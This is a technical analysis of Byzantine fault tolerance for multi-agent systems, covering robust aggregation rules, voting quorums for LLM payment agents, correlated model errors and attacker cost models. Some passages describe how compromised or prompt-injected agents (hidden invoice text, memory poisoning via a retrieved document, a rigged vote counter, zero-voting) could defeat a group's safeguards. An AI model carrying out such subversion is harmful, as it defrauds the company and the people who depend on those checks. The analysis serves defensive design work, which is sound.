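Krum may therefore return an attacker's answer, so the proof must show that this answer can do only limited harm. Every honest answer has *f* + 1 answers outside its neighbourhood, and at least one of them is honest. All the neighbours are at least as close as that one, so the distances between honest answers limit an honest answer's score. A compromised answer can win only if its score is at least as low as every honest answer's. Some of its neighbours must be honest, so it has to lie fairly close to them.

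The proof requires *n* to be greater than 2*f* + 2 and the honest agents' answers to be accurate. In Blanchard and colleagues' setting, each answer is an estimate of a gradient, a list of numbers that describes how a small change in each of a model's parameters would affect the model's error. With one compromised agent among ten, the typical distance between an honest estimate and the true gradient must be less than 21% of the gradient's length. This limit falls to 17% with two compromised agents and 11% with three. The condition becomes harder to meet late in training, when the gradient is short. Each agent can make its estimates more accurate by using more data, but it needs 100 times as much to cut the typical error to a tenth.

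*Byzantine Machine Learning Made Easy by Resilient Averaging of Momentums* (2022) shows that if Krum counts one more neighbour, it can tolerate any number of compromised agents below half, which means four of ten instead of three. Practitioners often prefer MultiKrum, which averages several of the best-scoring answers, and Bareilles and colleagues give the first proof that it is robust. For ten agents with three compromised, their results put the worst-case error between 1.2 and 3.2 standard deviations of the honest answers for Krum, and between 1.7 and 2.8 for MultiKrum when it averages seven answers. The ranges overlap, so the proofs do not settle which rule is better in the worst case.

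*Generalized Byzantine-tolerant SGD* (2018) considers an attacker who corrupts a few numbers in every agent's answer, rather than every number in a few agents' answers. Any rule that returns one of the submitted answers then has no clean one to choose. Taking the median of each number separately still works if most agents' entries for that number are clean.

### Agents that hear only their neighbours

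Robots and sensors may have no collector and may reach only nearby agents. In that case, each agent repeatedly combines its neighbours' values with its own until the group's values converge. The standard rule is Weighted Mean-Subsequence-Reduced (W-MSR), which *Robust Multi-Agent LLMs under Byzantine Faults* (Lee, Yun and colleagues, 2026) credits to LeBlanc and colleagues (2013).

The designer picks a number *F* and assumes that no honest agent has more than *F* compromised neighbours. Under the rule described in *Maintaining Strong r-Robustness in Reconfigurable Multi-Robot Networks using Control Barrier Functions* (2024), an agent drops the *F* highest of the values above its own and the *F* lowest of the values below its own. If one side has fewer than *F* values, it drops them all. It then moves to a weighted average of its own value and the remaining values. Suppose *F* is 1 and an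 agent with the value 100 hears 98, 99, 103 and 1,000. It drops 98 and 1,000, and with equal weights it moves to 100.7.

The honest agents' values never leave the range they started in. A neighbour that reports a value above this range must be compromised. An agent has at most *F* such neighbours, so the filter removes them all.

Getting the honest agents to agree is harder, because the filter also removes honest values. Suppose ten agents form two teams of five. Each agent has links to everyone on its own team and to three agents on the other, and *F* is 3. One team starts at 90 and the other at 110. Every agent receives three values from the other team, drops all three and keeps its own value. The teams never agree, although each agent has links to seven of the other nine and none is compromised.

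A property called *r*-robustness prevents this deadlock. A network is *r*-robust if, for any two non-empty groups with no members in common, at least one group contains an agent with at least *r* neighbours outside its own group. *Robustness of Complex Networks with Implications for Consensus and Contagion* (2012) states that W-MSR brings the honest agents to agreement if the network is (2*F* + 1)-robust. This works because the honest agents with the highest values and those with the lowest form two such groups, so an agent in one of them has at least 2*F* + 1 neighbours outside its group. At least *F* + 1 of those neighbours are honest, and the agent can drop only *F* values on that side, so it moves towards the others. *A Survey of Graph-Theoretic Approaches for Analyzing the Resilience of Networked Control* (2022) reports that some networks that are only 2*F*-robust never reach agreement.

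For *F* = 3, the network must be 7-robust. Ten agents cannot meet this condition even if every agent is linked to every other, because if they are split into two teams of five, each agent has only five neighbours outside its team. Meeting it takes 13 fully linked agents, and three agents are 23% of that network.

The condition is sufficient but not necessary. In a fully linked group, ten agents are enough to tolerate three compromised ones. If the seven honest agents split into two camps, one camp has at most three members. Each of them hears from at least four honest agents in the other camp and can drop only three, so it keeps at least one opposing value. With four compromised agents and *F* = 4, the six honest agents can split three against three. If the compromised agents send each camp the value it already holds, every honest agent drops the three opposing values and the camps never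 agree. Ten agents therefore can't tolerate four compromised ones, which is consistent with the one-third limit.

It disappears if compromised agents must send everyone the same value, as they might over a shared radio channel. For that case, *r-Robustness and (r,s)-Robustness of Circulant Graphs* (2017) gives an exact condition, based on a related measure that also counts how many agents have enough links outside their group. Ten agents that are all linked to each other satisfy this condition with four compromised.

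The number *F* limits the compromised agents in each neighbourhood, not in the whole population. If 100 robots have ten neighbours each and *F* is 3, an attacker can break the assumption by compromising four neighbours of one honest robot, only 4% of the population.

Gao, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Active Secure Neighbor Selection in Multi-Agent Systems with Byzantine Attacks*, criticize W-MSR and similar rules for discarding honest values and needing many links. In their alternative, each agent sends its new value together with the values it received a moment earlier. Its neighbours recompute the result, cut off any agent whose value does not match, and form new links among the remaining agents. This approach needs only an (*F* + 1)-robust set of possible links, but it assumes that no attack is under way at the start and that every agent updates by a known formula, which language models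 do not. Lee and colleagues instead have language-model agents score their neighbours' answers and drop the lowest-scoring ones.

### Majority voting

On a yes-or-no question, an agent can't lie by a small amount, because its vote is either right or wrong. A filter also can't separate the attacker's votes from honest mistakes, because the votes are the same.

Suppose 30% of the agents always vote for the wrong answer and each honest agent votes for the right one with probability *p*. In a large group, the right answer gets about 0.7*p* of the vote, which is a majority only if *p* is above 71.4%. The threshold is 62.5% if 20% of the agents are compromised and 83.3% if 40% are.

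Adding agents helps if honest agents' accuracy is above the threshold, but eventually makes the result worse if it is below. With 30% of agents compromised and honest agents erring independently, a group of 100 reaches a correct majority 94.5% of the time if honest agents are right 80% of the time. If they are right 70% of the time, the figure is about 35% for a group of 100 and about 19% for a group of 1,000.

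A group of ten is too small to rely on these averages. The table shows the outcomes when honest agents are right 80% of the time, their errors are again independent, and a decision needs at least six votes.

| Compromised agents among ten | Correct majority | Tie | Wrong majority |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 96.7% | 2.6% | 0.6% |
| 1 | 91.4% | 6.6% | 2.0% |
| 2 | 79.7% | 14.7% | 5.6% |
| 3 | 57.7% | 27.5% | 14.8% |
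| 4 | 26.2% | 39.3% | 34.5% |

With three of the ten agents compromised, the vote is hardly better than asking one agent at random, which gives the right answer 56% of the time. A single agent known to be honest would be right 80% of the time. The compromised share is within the one-third limit and well below the median's breakdown point, so the losses come from mistakes by honest agents. These mistakes now matter much more because the correct side needs six of the seven honest votes to win.

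Raising the quorum to seven, as in the payment system, cuts the chance of a wrong decision from 14.8% to 3.3%. But a correct decision then requires all seven honest agents to be right, which happens only 21% of the time. In the remaining 76% of cases, the group reaches no decision. These figures hold only if the agents' errors are independent, and agents that share a model may make the same mistakes.

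Questions with many possible answers favour the honest agents, because their mistakes tend to scatter. Suppose the question is which of several hundred suppliers sent a shipment, and the answer with the most votes wins. If the honest agents who err never name the attacker's choice and rarely agree with one another, a large group with 30% compromised needs 0.7*p* to exceed only 0.3, so the accuracy honest agents need falls from 71.4% to 42.9%. In the group of ten with three compromised, four correct votes now beat the attacker's three, and the chance of a correct result rises from 57.7% to 96.7%. With four compromised agents, that chance is 65.5%.

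An attacker can reduce this advantage by voting for a wrong answer that honest agents often give, such as a supplier with a similar name. If half of the honest errors fall on that supplier, the accuracy honest agents need in a large group rises to 61.9%. If all of them do, the required accuracy is the same as for a yes-or-no question.

### Choosing between written answers

Vote counting works only if the collector can tell which answers match. Language-model agents often answer in paragraphs, and two correct paragraphs rarely have the same wording. In *Securing Multi-Agent Systems by Design*, Wang, Chen and Gong (2026) propose a rule called SecMAS for this case. It applies when *m* agents answer the same question separately and at most *f* of them are compromised.

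An embedding model converts each answer into a list of numbers, called an embedding. Texts with similar meanings get embeddings that point in similar directions. The rule compares embeddings by their cosine similarity, which is 1 if they point in the same direction, 0 if at right angles and −1 if opposite. Each answer's score is the sum of its similarities to the *m* − *f* − 2 other answers most like it. The manager agent, which assigned the question, adopts the answer with the highest score.

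For embeddings scaled to the same length, this procedure ranks answers in the same order as Krum. Returning one of the submitted answers makes sense for text, because taking the median of each number in the embeddings separately would give a result that doesn't correspond to any paragraph. Wang and colleagues also point out that the individual numbers in an embedding generally have no meaning of their own.

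The security proof assumes that the embeddings of honest agents' answers cluster around the embedding of the correct answer. For every margin of error ε between 0 and 1, the probability that an honest answer's similarity to the correct one exceeds 1 − ε must be greater than 1 − exp(−ε²/2σ²). The constant σ describes how widely honest answers scatter.

Wang and colleagues' theorem on untargeted attacks, in which the attacker wants any wrong answer, then states that the chosen answer has a similarity to the correct one of more than

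1 − *C*²ε, where *C* = 1 + 2√((*m* − *f* − 2)/(*m* − 2*f* − 1)),

with probability greater than 1 − *m* exp(−ε²/2σ²).

The proof uses the same steps as Krum's. Suppose every honest answer is within the margin ε of the correct one. Any two honest answers then have a similarity above 1 − 4ε. With ten agents and three compromised, each answer has five neighbours. An honest answer has six other honest answers to compare with, so at least one of them is outside its neighbourhood. Its five neighbours are at least as similar to it as that one is, so its score is above 5(1 − 4ε). A compromised answer must match this score to win. At most two of its neighbours are also compromised, so at least three are honest, and it must be close to at least one of them. Since that honest answer is close to the correct one, the compromised answer cannot be far from the correct one.

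*C*² is the factor by which the honest agents' margin of error can grow. For ten agents, it is 10.2 with two compromised, 12.8 with three and 25 with four. When the factor is large, the honest answers must be extremely accurate for the theorem's guarantee to be useful.

| Compromised agents assumed (*f*) | *C*² | Honest similarity needed to guarantee a result above 0 | Honest similarity needed to guarantee a result above 0.9 |
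|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 10.2 | 0.902 | 0.990 |
| 3 | 12.8 | 0.922 | 0.992 |
| 4 | 25.0 | 0.960 | 0.996 |

The theorem requires all the honest answers to meet the similarity threshold at the same time. For a 95% guarantee with ten agents, each honest answer must fall short less than once in 200 times.

Real answers are probably not this consistent. In Wang and colleagues' tests without an attack, SecMAS's final answers had an average similarity to the correct ones of roughly 0.80 to 0.84. If individual honest answers were about as close, the guaranteed minimum similarity with three compromised agents would be −1.05 or lower, which is no guarantee at all because a cosine is never below −1. The comparison is rough, because the test figures describe final answers assembled from several subtasks, while the theorem concerns the answers to a single subtask. SecMAS may still work well in practice,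 but that has to be shown by experiments.

Wang and colleagues acknowledge that the guarantee may fail if honest agents perform poorly. They also suggest that developers who don't know how many agents are compromised can set *f* to *m*/2 − 1, which is four for a group of ten. This setting has the weakest guarantee in the table.

Even a strong guarantee would cover only similarity of meaning as the embedding model measures it, and two payment instructions that differ only in one digit of the account number may have almost identical embeddings. A second theorem, on targeted attacks, limits how similar the chosen answer can be to the one the attacker wants, but it gives little protection when the attacker's answer closely resembles the correct one. For example, if the two have a similarity of 0.95 and three of ten agents are compromised, the theorem rules out the attacker's exact text only if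 the honest answers have a similarity above 0.996 to the correct one.

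## How the assumed fraction is justified

The guarantees in the preceding sections hold only if the attacker controls at most *f* agents, and no proof can show that a real attacker will stay within that limit. A company that builds its payment system to survive three compromised agents out of ten needs some other reason to believe that a fourth will not be compromised. It can offer four kinds of reason, each supported by different data.

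| Reason for assuming at most three of ten | Data needed |
|---|---|
| The protocol can bear no more | None about attackers |
| Measured compromise rates are lower | Compromises among comparable agents over a stated period, including those found late |
| Corrupting a fourth agent would cost too much | The cheapest way to control four agents, and what the attacker would gain |
| The agents fail independently | Each agent's own compromise rate, and how often several fell together |

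### The most the protocol can bear

The 30% usually assumed reflects the largest share of compromised agents the protocol can tolerate. That limit does not depend on how many of a company's agents attackers have actually compromised.

Setting *f* to three is still reasonable when nobody knows anything about the attackers, because a protocol that tolerates three compromised agents also tolerates one or two. But with a quorum of seven, planning for three silent attackers leaves no room for honest agents to refuse a valid invoice by mistake. Planning for two leaves room for one such agent, and planning for one leaves room for two.

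To judge how likely a fourth compromised agent is, the company needs evidence about attackers.

### Measured compromise rates

Researchers have argued about what rate of compromise is realistic in federated learning, where many devices, called clients, train a shared model on their own data and send their updates to a server that combines them. *Back to the Drawing Board* (Shejwalkar, Houmansadr and colleagues, 2021) criticized earlier studies for assuming that attackers controlled 20% to 50% of the clients. Google's Gboard keyboard, which uses federated learning, has about a billion installations, so an attacker with 25% of them would control about 250 million phones.

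Shejwalkar and colleagues proposed much lower ceilings on the share of clients an attacker could compromise. An attacker who can only tamper with the data on a device might compromise up to 0.1% of clients, and one who must break into the device and write its updates directly might manage up to 0.01%. These ceilings are 300 and 3,000 times lower than 30%, but they come from surveys and discussions among experts, not from measurements.

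At these rates, even plain averaging often worked. In a simulation with a standard set of photographs, tampering with the data on 0.1% of clients lowered the model's accuracy from 86.6% to 85.1%, and direct control of 0.01% of clients lowered it to 82.9%. The paper's phrase "highly robust" is too strong for some other results. On the Purchase dataset, direct control of 0.01% of clients cut accuracy from 85.4% to 76.4%. Robust aggregation rules kept the loss below one percentage point in most settings, even with 1% of clients compromised.

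Plain averaging works despite compromised clients because the server picks only a few clients for each round of training. If it picks 50 and 0.01% of all clients are compromised, 99.5% of rounds include no compromised client. Ten payment agents that all vote on every invoice lack this protection, because any compromised agent among them votes every time.

The low rates are also hard to apply to a group of only ten agents, where one compromised agent is already 10%. They can only be used as the probability that each agent is compromised. If that probability were 0.1% and each agent were compromised independently, four or more would be compromised in about one in five billion cases. That figure is so low almost entirely because the calculation assumes independence.

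Shejwalkar and colleagues treat groups of up to 100 organizations, such as banks and hospitals, as a separate case. They argue that attackers are unlikely to take over these organizations, because contracts bind them and professionals maintain their software, but they give no compromise rate. The ten payment agents fit this group size but lack the case's main protection, because one company runs them all.

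Later work has partly accepted the criticism. *BadSampler* (2024) agrees that earlier studies made unrealistic assumptions and tests its new poisoning attack within the proposed ranges. In *Fake or Compromised?*, Mozaffari, Choudhary and Houmansadr (2024) trace much of the disagreement to two kinds of attacker. Some studies assume that the attacker breaks into less than 1% of real devices, while others assume that it creates fake clients and controls more than 10% of the total. On this view, the realistic rate depends on how easily an outsider can join, so no single rate suits every system. Houmansadr also co-wrote the 2021 paper, so the two are not independent opinions.

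A measured rate of compromise also needs a stated period, because undetected compromises accumulate. Suppose an attacker has a 1% chance of compromising each agent in any month, independently, and nobody detects it. The chance that four or more of the ten agents are compromised is 2% after one year and 36% after three. If the company restored every agent from a clean copy each month, the chance of four or more being compromised in any one month would be about two in a million.

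Records of past incidents probably understate the rate of compromise, because some compromises leave no trace when they happen. Chu describes an agent that retrieves a malicious document during a routine web search. The document corrupts the agent's long-term memory and changes its behaviour weeks later, in an unrelated session. An audit before then would count the agent as honest.

### The cost of one more agent

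Shejwalkar and colleagues justify their low limits on the compromised fraction by the cost of an attack. An attacker who wants many phones could buy them for about $25 each and unlock them, rent access to phones already hijacked by others, or compromise a popular app. Buying 250 million phones would cost more than $6 billion. The attacker would also need engineers to keep the malicious code working as the target app changed, and those engineers could make money more directly through ransomware or bank fraud.

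That last point does not apply to a company whose agents approve payments, because an attacker who controls the vote can use it to commit bank fraud. The attacker also needs to compromise only four agents, rather than millions.

A company should compare the cost of an attack with everything the attacker could take before somebody notices. Suppose breaking into one payment agent costs $15,000. Breaking into four would cost $60,000, which is more than a $40,000 invoice is worth. But an attacker who keeps control of the four agents can use them on a second invoice and make a profit.

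The $60,000 figure also holds only if the attacker must pay for each agent separately. If one administrator's password opens all ten agents, the fourth costs nothing extra. The relevant price is therefore that of the cheapest way to compromise any four agents. Shejwalkar and colleagues argue that an insider who could control more than 10% of clients could probably take over the server too, and no assumption about the clients covers that. In the payment system, an administrator who can alter four agents may be able to instruct the bank directly.

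Creating new agents can be easier than corrupting existing ones. Security researchers call this a Sybil attack, after a 2002 paper by John Douceur. He showed that, without a central authority to vouch for identities, such attacks are always possible except under unrealistic assumptions about the participants' resources. To make up one third of a group, an attacker needs half as many fake agents as there are honest ones, for example five fake agents in a group with ten honest ones.

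Mozaffari and colleagues compared the two methods in a simulation. One thousand clients trained a model to sort photographs into ten categories, and the server combined their updates by taking the median. In the hybrid attack, the attacker breaks into a few real clients, trains an image generator on their photographs, and gives the fake clients synthetic photographs. The table shows the results when about 20% of all clients were malicious. Random guessing would score 10%.

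| Attack | Real clients compromised | Fake clients added | Assumed cost | Model's accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compromised clients only | 200 | 0 | $20,000 | 10.6% |
| Hybrid | 5 | 244 | $500 | 11.5% |
| Hybrid | 1 | 249 | $250 | 13.3% |
| Fake clients only | 0 | 251 | $251 | 32.8% |

With five real clients and 244 fakes, the attacker did nearly as much damage as with 200 real clients, at one-fortieth of the cost. That ratio depends on assumed costs. Mozaffari and colleagues supposed that an attacker can rent any hijacked device for $1 and that only one device in 100 runs the target application, so a usable real client costs $100.

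Shejwalkar and colleagues exclude fake clients by assuming the operator already has adequate protection against them. The company can make the same assumption if it registers every agent itself. Getting a fourth agent is then no harder for an attacker than getting the credential used to register agents, so the company should guard that credential at least as well as the agents.

### Independent break-ins and shared weaknesses

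Suppose each of the ten agents has a 10% chance of being compromised. If the chances are independent, four or more agents are compromised 1.3% of the time. If all ten share one weakness, and the attacker has a 10% chance of finding it, all ten are compromised 10% of the time. The average rate is one agent in ten in both cases, so the company needs records of which agents were compromised together to tell the cases apart.

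Adding agents helps only against independent break-ins. If each of 100 agents has an independent 10% chance of being compromised, the chance that 34 or more are compromised is less than one in a billion. If there is also a 1% chance that a shared weakness compromises every agent, the risk is at least 1%, however many agents the company adds.

In a common-cause failure, a weakness in a shared component may compromise every agent that uses it. The protocol tolerates *f* compromised agents, so no more than *f* agents may share any one model, vendor or credential. With ten agents and *f* = 3, the system needs at least four models, four vendors and four credentials. The same limit applies to components that are easier to overlook, such as a prompt template, a document store or the software that reads invoices.

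A system that meets the rule is still at risk, because two components can fail at once. The next table is based on three assumptions: the attacker has a 10% chance of finding a weakness in each model, these chances are independent, and a weakness gives the attacker control of every agent built on that model.

| Models | Agents on each | Chance of four or more compromised | Chance of seven or more compromised |
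|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 10.0% | 10.0% |
| 2 | 5, 5 | 19.0% | 1.0% |
| 3 | 4, 3, 3 | 10.9% | 1.9% |
| 4 | 3, 3, 2, 2 | 5.2% | 0.4% |
| 5 | 2 each | 8.1% | 0.05% |
| 10 | 1 each | 1.3% | under 0.01% |

The risk of exceeding the protocol's limit is nearly twice as high with two models as with one, because a weakness in either gives the attacker five agents. The system needs at least four models to stay within the limit when any one of them has a weakness. The risk rises again with five models because there are more pairs that could fail together, and any pair exceeds the limit. But with five, the company can lose one model and still survive a separate break-in at one other agent.

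The last column shows how often the attacker can fill a quorum of seven without deceiving any honest agent. Using two models instead of one cuts that risk by nine tenths. Two models are therefore better if the company is more worried about an attacker who can approve payments alone than about contradictory decisions.

### Shared errors among language models

These calculations treat different models as independent. Software engineers once made a similar assumption in N-version programming, where separate teams wrote the same program in the hope that their mistakes would differ. Knight and Leveson (1986), cited by He and Yu, found in an experiment that separately produced versions can fail together.

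Language models often give the same wrong answer. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of 71 models to 14,042 multiple-choice questions, and of 349 models to another 12,032. For each pair of models, it considered only the questions both got wrong. In the group of 71, pairs chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with the 33% expected if they had picked among the wrong answers at random. In the group of 349, the figures were 42% and 13%.

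Buying models from different vendors reduced shared errors only a little. With other measured features held equal, two models from the same company agreed on wrong answers two to seven percentage points more often than two from different companies. More accurate models shared more errors, even across companies. One Google model and one from a company called Writer gave the same answer on 99.87% of the questions both got wrong, yet a company that ran three agents on each would have believed it was following the rule. Kim and colleagues knew of no publicly stated connection between the two models.

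Two models can easily share more wrong answers than random picking would produce, because some wrong answers are likely to be chosen by any model. In *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, Tieman and Markou (2026) corrected for this by checking how often other models gave the same wrong answer. They tested 38 models on ten sets of questions and scored each pair of models so that 0 meant no more shared failure than expected and 1 meant the maximum possible.

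They also tried to predict which pairs of models would fail together from how similar their answers to open-ended questions were. They measured similarity by how much better two models' texts compressed together than separately, since texts with common patterns compress well together, and corrected for how often each character appeared. The pairs most alike by this measure had an average shared-failure score of 0.167, while the least alike had 0.086. When they compared the answers by meaning instead, the scores of similar and dissimilar pairs were almost the same.

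A company could use such a test to choose its four models. But the relationship is weak, with a rank correlation of about −0.2 after adjusting for the models' ability and the similarity of their meanings. Tieman and Markou also tested models without the tools and instructions that agents normally have. Even the least similar pairs failed together more often than expected.

Shared errors can cancel the benefit of voting. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that failed a legal question chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of the questions, compared with 90.5% for the best single model. At least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions, but the vote could not identify which one.

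All three studies measured mistakes in answering questions, not how often attackers compromise several models at once. They provide little evidence about attacks that use stolen passwords. They are more relevant to attacks that rely on deception, such as a forged invoice, because these succeed through the agents' own mistakes.

Agreement between pairs is also insufficient, as He and Yu point out, because it does not determine how often a whole quorum is wrong. Suppose three agents are each wrong half the time, and any two of them err independently of each other. If the errors of all three are fully independent, all three are wrong 12.5% of the time. But the same pairwise figures are compatible with all three being wrong 25% of the time, or never. To set a quorum, the company needs to count how many agents approve the same bad invoice.

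### The Honest Quorum Problem

He and Yu build a theory around that count. In their model, a group of validators judges a proposed action, such as paying an invoice. Every validator receives the same request, evidence and policy, and returns a signed vote to endorse, reject or abstain. The action goes ahead once *q* validators endorse it. Honest validators may make correlated errors. The Honest Quorum Problem arises when at least *q* honest validators endorse an invalid action.

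He and Yu prove that agents can approve an invalid request even when none of them is compromised, and that no method of counting votes can rule this out. Seven signed endorsements of a genuine invoice look exactly like seven of a forged one, so any rule that relies only on signatures and votes must accept both or neither. A company needs something more, such as a fixed check against its purchase orders, a trusted verifier, independent evidence, or a limit on how many honest agents will approve the same invalid request.

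By another theorem, if the agents built on one model can form a quorum by themselves, the chance of a wrong approval is at least the chance that an input fools them all. Adding more copies of that model cannot lower this minimum.

The two allowances that He and Yu add to *f* are limits that hold except with some small stated probability. The safety allowance, *e*, limits wrong endorsements by honest agents, and the liveness allowance, *u*, limits honest votes missing from a valid request. A quorum *q* must meet three conditions:

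- *q* > *f* + *e*, so that an invalid request cannot pass.
- 2*q* − *n* > *f*, so that contradictory decisions cannot both pass.
- *q* ≤ *n* − *f* − *u*, so that a valid request can pass.

The condition against contradictory decisions doesn't include *e*, because an honest agent that misjudges a request still votes only once.

Together, the last two conditions require *n* > 3*f* + 2*u*. If 30% of agents are compromised, *u* must be less than 5% of all agents, or about one honest agent in 14. With 100 agents and 30 compromised, a quorum of 66 tolerates up to 35 honest agents approving an invalid request, but only four honest votes missing from a valid one. To tolerate three compromised agents and two missing honest votes, the company would need 14 agents, so only 21% of them could be compromised. A system whose honest agents often reject good requests therefore cannot be guaranteed to keep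 working with 30% of its agents compromised.

He and Yu illustrate the conditions with seven validators, one of them compromised. They suppose that in a committee of seven copies of one model, up to five honest validators may approve an invalid change and up to two may withhold support from a valid one. The quorum would have to be at least seven and at most four, so no quorum works. They suppose these numbers fall to two and one in a committee drawn from three model families, where a quorum of exactly five works. They invented the numbers for the example and ran no experiments, so the benefit of a mixed committee is an assumption here.

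The proposed remedy is to measure the allowances *e* and *u* before relying on the vote. The operator tests possible committees on requests with known answers, estimates both allowances with a margin for uncertainty, and chooses a committee and quorum that meet the conditions. The operator records the result in a signed profile, along with the models, prompts, tools and sources of evidence used. When a real request arrives, the system checks that the tests covered that kind of request and that nothing in the profile has changed. If either check fails, the system passes the request to a person or refuses to act. The profile expires after a set time, typically 30 days, or immediately if a model changes.

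Testing is a sounder basis than assuming independence, but it can't measure rare failures well. If 500 forged invoices produce no wrong approval, the company can be 95% confident only that the rate of wrong approvals is below about 0.6%. He and Yu acknowledge that a few hundred examples cannot support a claim of one failure in a million.

Attackers create a harder problem because they choose which invoices to send. The safety allowance is meant to cover the worst invalid request of the kind tested, but the method in the worked example estimates how often sampled requests cause trouble. An attacker needs only one request that the allowance doesn't cover, and can look for it after the tests are finished. He and Yu propose either a limit that holds for everything the attacker could do or a larger *f* that includes the honest agents the attacker could influence. Both proposals are logically sound,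 but to apply either one, the company would have to know how its agents respond to tricks nobody has tried.

### Unsafe groups from a safe population

If the company draws a group of agents at random for each invoice, the compromised share of the group can exceed the one-third limit even though the compromised share of the population does not. The table shows how this risk depends on the group's size and the compromised share of a large population.

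| Share of population compromised | Groups of 10 beyond the limit | Groups of 100 beyond the limit | Groups of 1,000 beyond the limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.3% | under 0.001% | under 0.001% |
| 20% | 12.1% | 0.07% | under 0.001% |
| 30% | 35.0% | 22% | 1.1% |

When 30% of the population is compromised, it is so close to the limit that even groups of 100 often exceed it. To keep the risk of exceeding the limit below 1% for groups of ten, the company must hold the population's compromised share to about 9%.

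The risk accumulates across invoices. With 10% of the population compromised, a single group exceeds the limit 1.3% of the time, but the chance that at least one of 54 groups exceeds it is about 50%. An attacker who can wait or submit many invoices will eventually get a group that exceeds the limit.

Work that passes through several agents in turn is even more fragile. Suppose an invoice goes through five steps, from reading the document to instructing the bank, and one randomly chosen agent handles each step. If 30% of agents are compromised, all five agents are honest only 16.8% of the time. The company could assign seven agents to each step and follow the majority. Each group then has an honest majority 87.4% of the time, and all five groups have one 51% of the time.

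If honest agents never make mistakes, reaching 95% this way takes 31 agents at each step, or 155 in total. A single agent at each step would do as well if only about 1% of the population were compromised. For long chains, lowering the compromise rate helps far more than adding voters.

### Compromise that spreads

A fixed *f* can quickly become too low if compromised agents are able to subvert the peers that trust them. In a standard epidemic model of the ten payment agents, an attacker compromises one, and each newly compromised agent then tries once to subvert every agent that is still honest. If each attempt has a 5% chance of success, the attacker exceeds the protocol's limit, with four or more agents compromised, in 8% of cases without another break-in from outside. If each attempt has a 10% chance, this happens in 34% of cases.

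Restricting what agents can send one another slows the spread of a compromise. A vote that contains only "pay" or "refuse", an invoice number and a signature leaves little room for malicious instructions, unlike a written explanation. In He and Yu's procedure, each validator receives its own isolated package of evidence and returns a structured judgment to the service that counts the votes, so validators do not need to read one another's reasoning.

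Isolation does not help if the package carries the attack. All ten agents read the same invoice, and He and Yu warn that a poisoned source can mislead validators that would otherwise reason differently. If hidden text in the invoice can take control of any agent that reads it, the attacker may control all ten at once, and the company would have to set *f* to ten. No vote among those agents can then protect the payment, so the company must remove the hidden text before the agents read the invoice or check the payment without relying on them.

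## Experiments with voting, sensing and learning agents

When agents exchange only votes, measurements or model updates, an experimenter can set the exact share of compromised agents and compare the group's answer with a known correct one. The experimenter must also decide how the compromised agents behave, which can affect the result as much as their number.

### Votes in a factory network

*Decentralized Multi-Agent Swarms for Autonomous Grid Security in Industrial IoT* (Singh, Roy and Agrawal, 2026) tested a voting system that protects factory equipment from intruders. The test network had 2,000 emulated devices, such as cameras and robot controllers, connected through 25 gateways (small computers that each handled about 80 devices). An agent on every gateway watched the traffic. The normal traffic came from a car factory, and the experimenters generated the attacks.

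An agent that notices something odd gives it a threat score between 0 and 1. If the score exceeds 0.45, the agent asks the others to vote by scoring the same evidence. It collects votes for half a millisecond and averages them, giving more weight to voters that have a good record and are close to it. If at least 17 agents have replied and the average exceeds 0.75, it announces the result and all the agents cut off the suspect device.

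| Compromised agents | Accuracy | False alarms | Average response time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 98.8% | 1.8% | 0.85 ms |
| 10% | 98.2% | 2.3% | 0.91 ms |
| 20% | 97.1% | 3.1% | 1.02 ms |
| 30% | 95.4% | 4.8% | 1.18 ms |
| 40% | 89.2% | 9.5% | 1.45 ms |

With no agents compromised, gateways that judged by themselves were right 88.7% of the time, and voting added about ten percentage points. With 40% compromised, voting was only half a point better than uncompromised gateways working alone. This comparison favors local detection, because a compromised gateway working alone would leave its own 80 devices unprotected.

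Accuracy drops by 3.4 points as the compromised share rises from 0% to 30%, then by another 6.2 points from 30% to 40%. Singh and colleagues think this supports the one-third limit, under which 25 agents tolerate eight compromised ones. But they measured nothing between 30% and 40%, so we can't tell from their data whether the steeper decline begins with the ninth compromised agent.

The compromised agents also voted at random, and random votes would produce a similar curve under any averaging rule. Random scores between 0 and 1 average 0.5, which pulls the result below the required 0.75. If all votes have equal weight, the honest agents' average score for a real threat must exceed 0.78 when 10% of agents are compromised, 0.81 at 20%, 0.86 at 30% and 0.92 at 40%. This minimum rises slightly more at each step, with no sudden jump when one third of agents are compromised.

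An attacker who wanted to protect an intruder would vote zero instead. Seven such agents, or 28% of the 25, are within the system's claimed tolerance but could block every quarantine, because the average vote could not exceed 0.72 even if the other 18 agents were certain of the threat. Reputation would gradually reduce the weight of agents that kept voting wrongly, but agents that voted honestly until the intrusion would still have full weight.

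The accompanying proof is only a sketch. It covers attackers who falsely accuse a device but not those who vote zero. Singh and colleagues conclude from it that honest votes will "likely" prevail, and they acknowledge that coordinated attackers could do more damage than their random voters did.

The rise in false alarms is harder to explain, since votes that average 0.5 should make it less likely that an innocent device is cut off. The weighting may be the cause. As the paper describes the protocol, each agent multiplies its score by its own reputation before sending its vote. An honest agent with the starting reputation of 0.5 can send at most 0.5, but a compromised one could send 1. If all agents have that reputation, distance is ignored and the collector does not check the votes, eight compromised agents could cut off any device that the honest agents scored above about 0.16, and ten could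 cut off any device.

### A compromised vote counter

In this system, the agent that calls a vote also counts it and announces the result. A single compromised agent, 4% of the group, could announce the result of a vote that never took place and make all the gateways cut off a working controller. It could repeat this until the factory stopped. The published protocol has no step for the other agents to check the count, and an experiment with random voters does not test for this attack.

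A compromised counter could also announce the result to only some of the agents, so the agents would disagree about whether the device is cut off. Or it could ignore an intrusion on its own gateway. Another agent that noticed the intruder could call a vote, but it might have little evidence about a device it does not monitor.

One remedy is to attach the signed votes to the announcement so that every agent can recount them. But seventeen ordinary 64-byte digital signatures take up 1,088 bytes, and this system keeps its messages under 256 bytes. Another remedy is for every agent to send its vote to all the others, which takes 600 messages instead of 24 replies. Compromised agents could then send different votes to different agents, and the classical one-third limit would become relevant. They cannot do this in the system as tested, because each voter reports to only one collector.

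The reported average response time was 4.2 ms, even with a 50 ms delay added to the network and 2% of messages lost. A vote requires a request and a reply, so it cannot finish that quickly if both messages are delayed by 50 ms. Either the delay affected only some messages or the agents often acted without a vote.

### Robots that measure together

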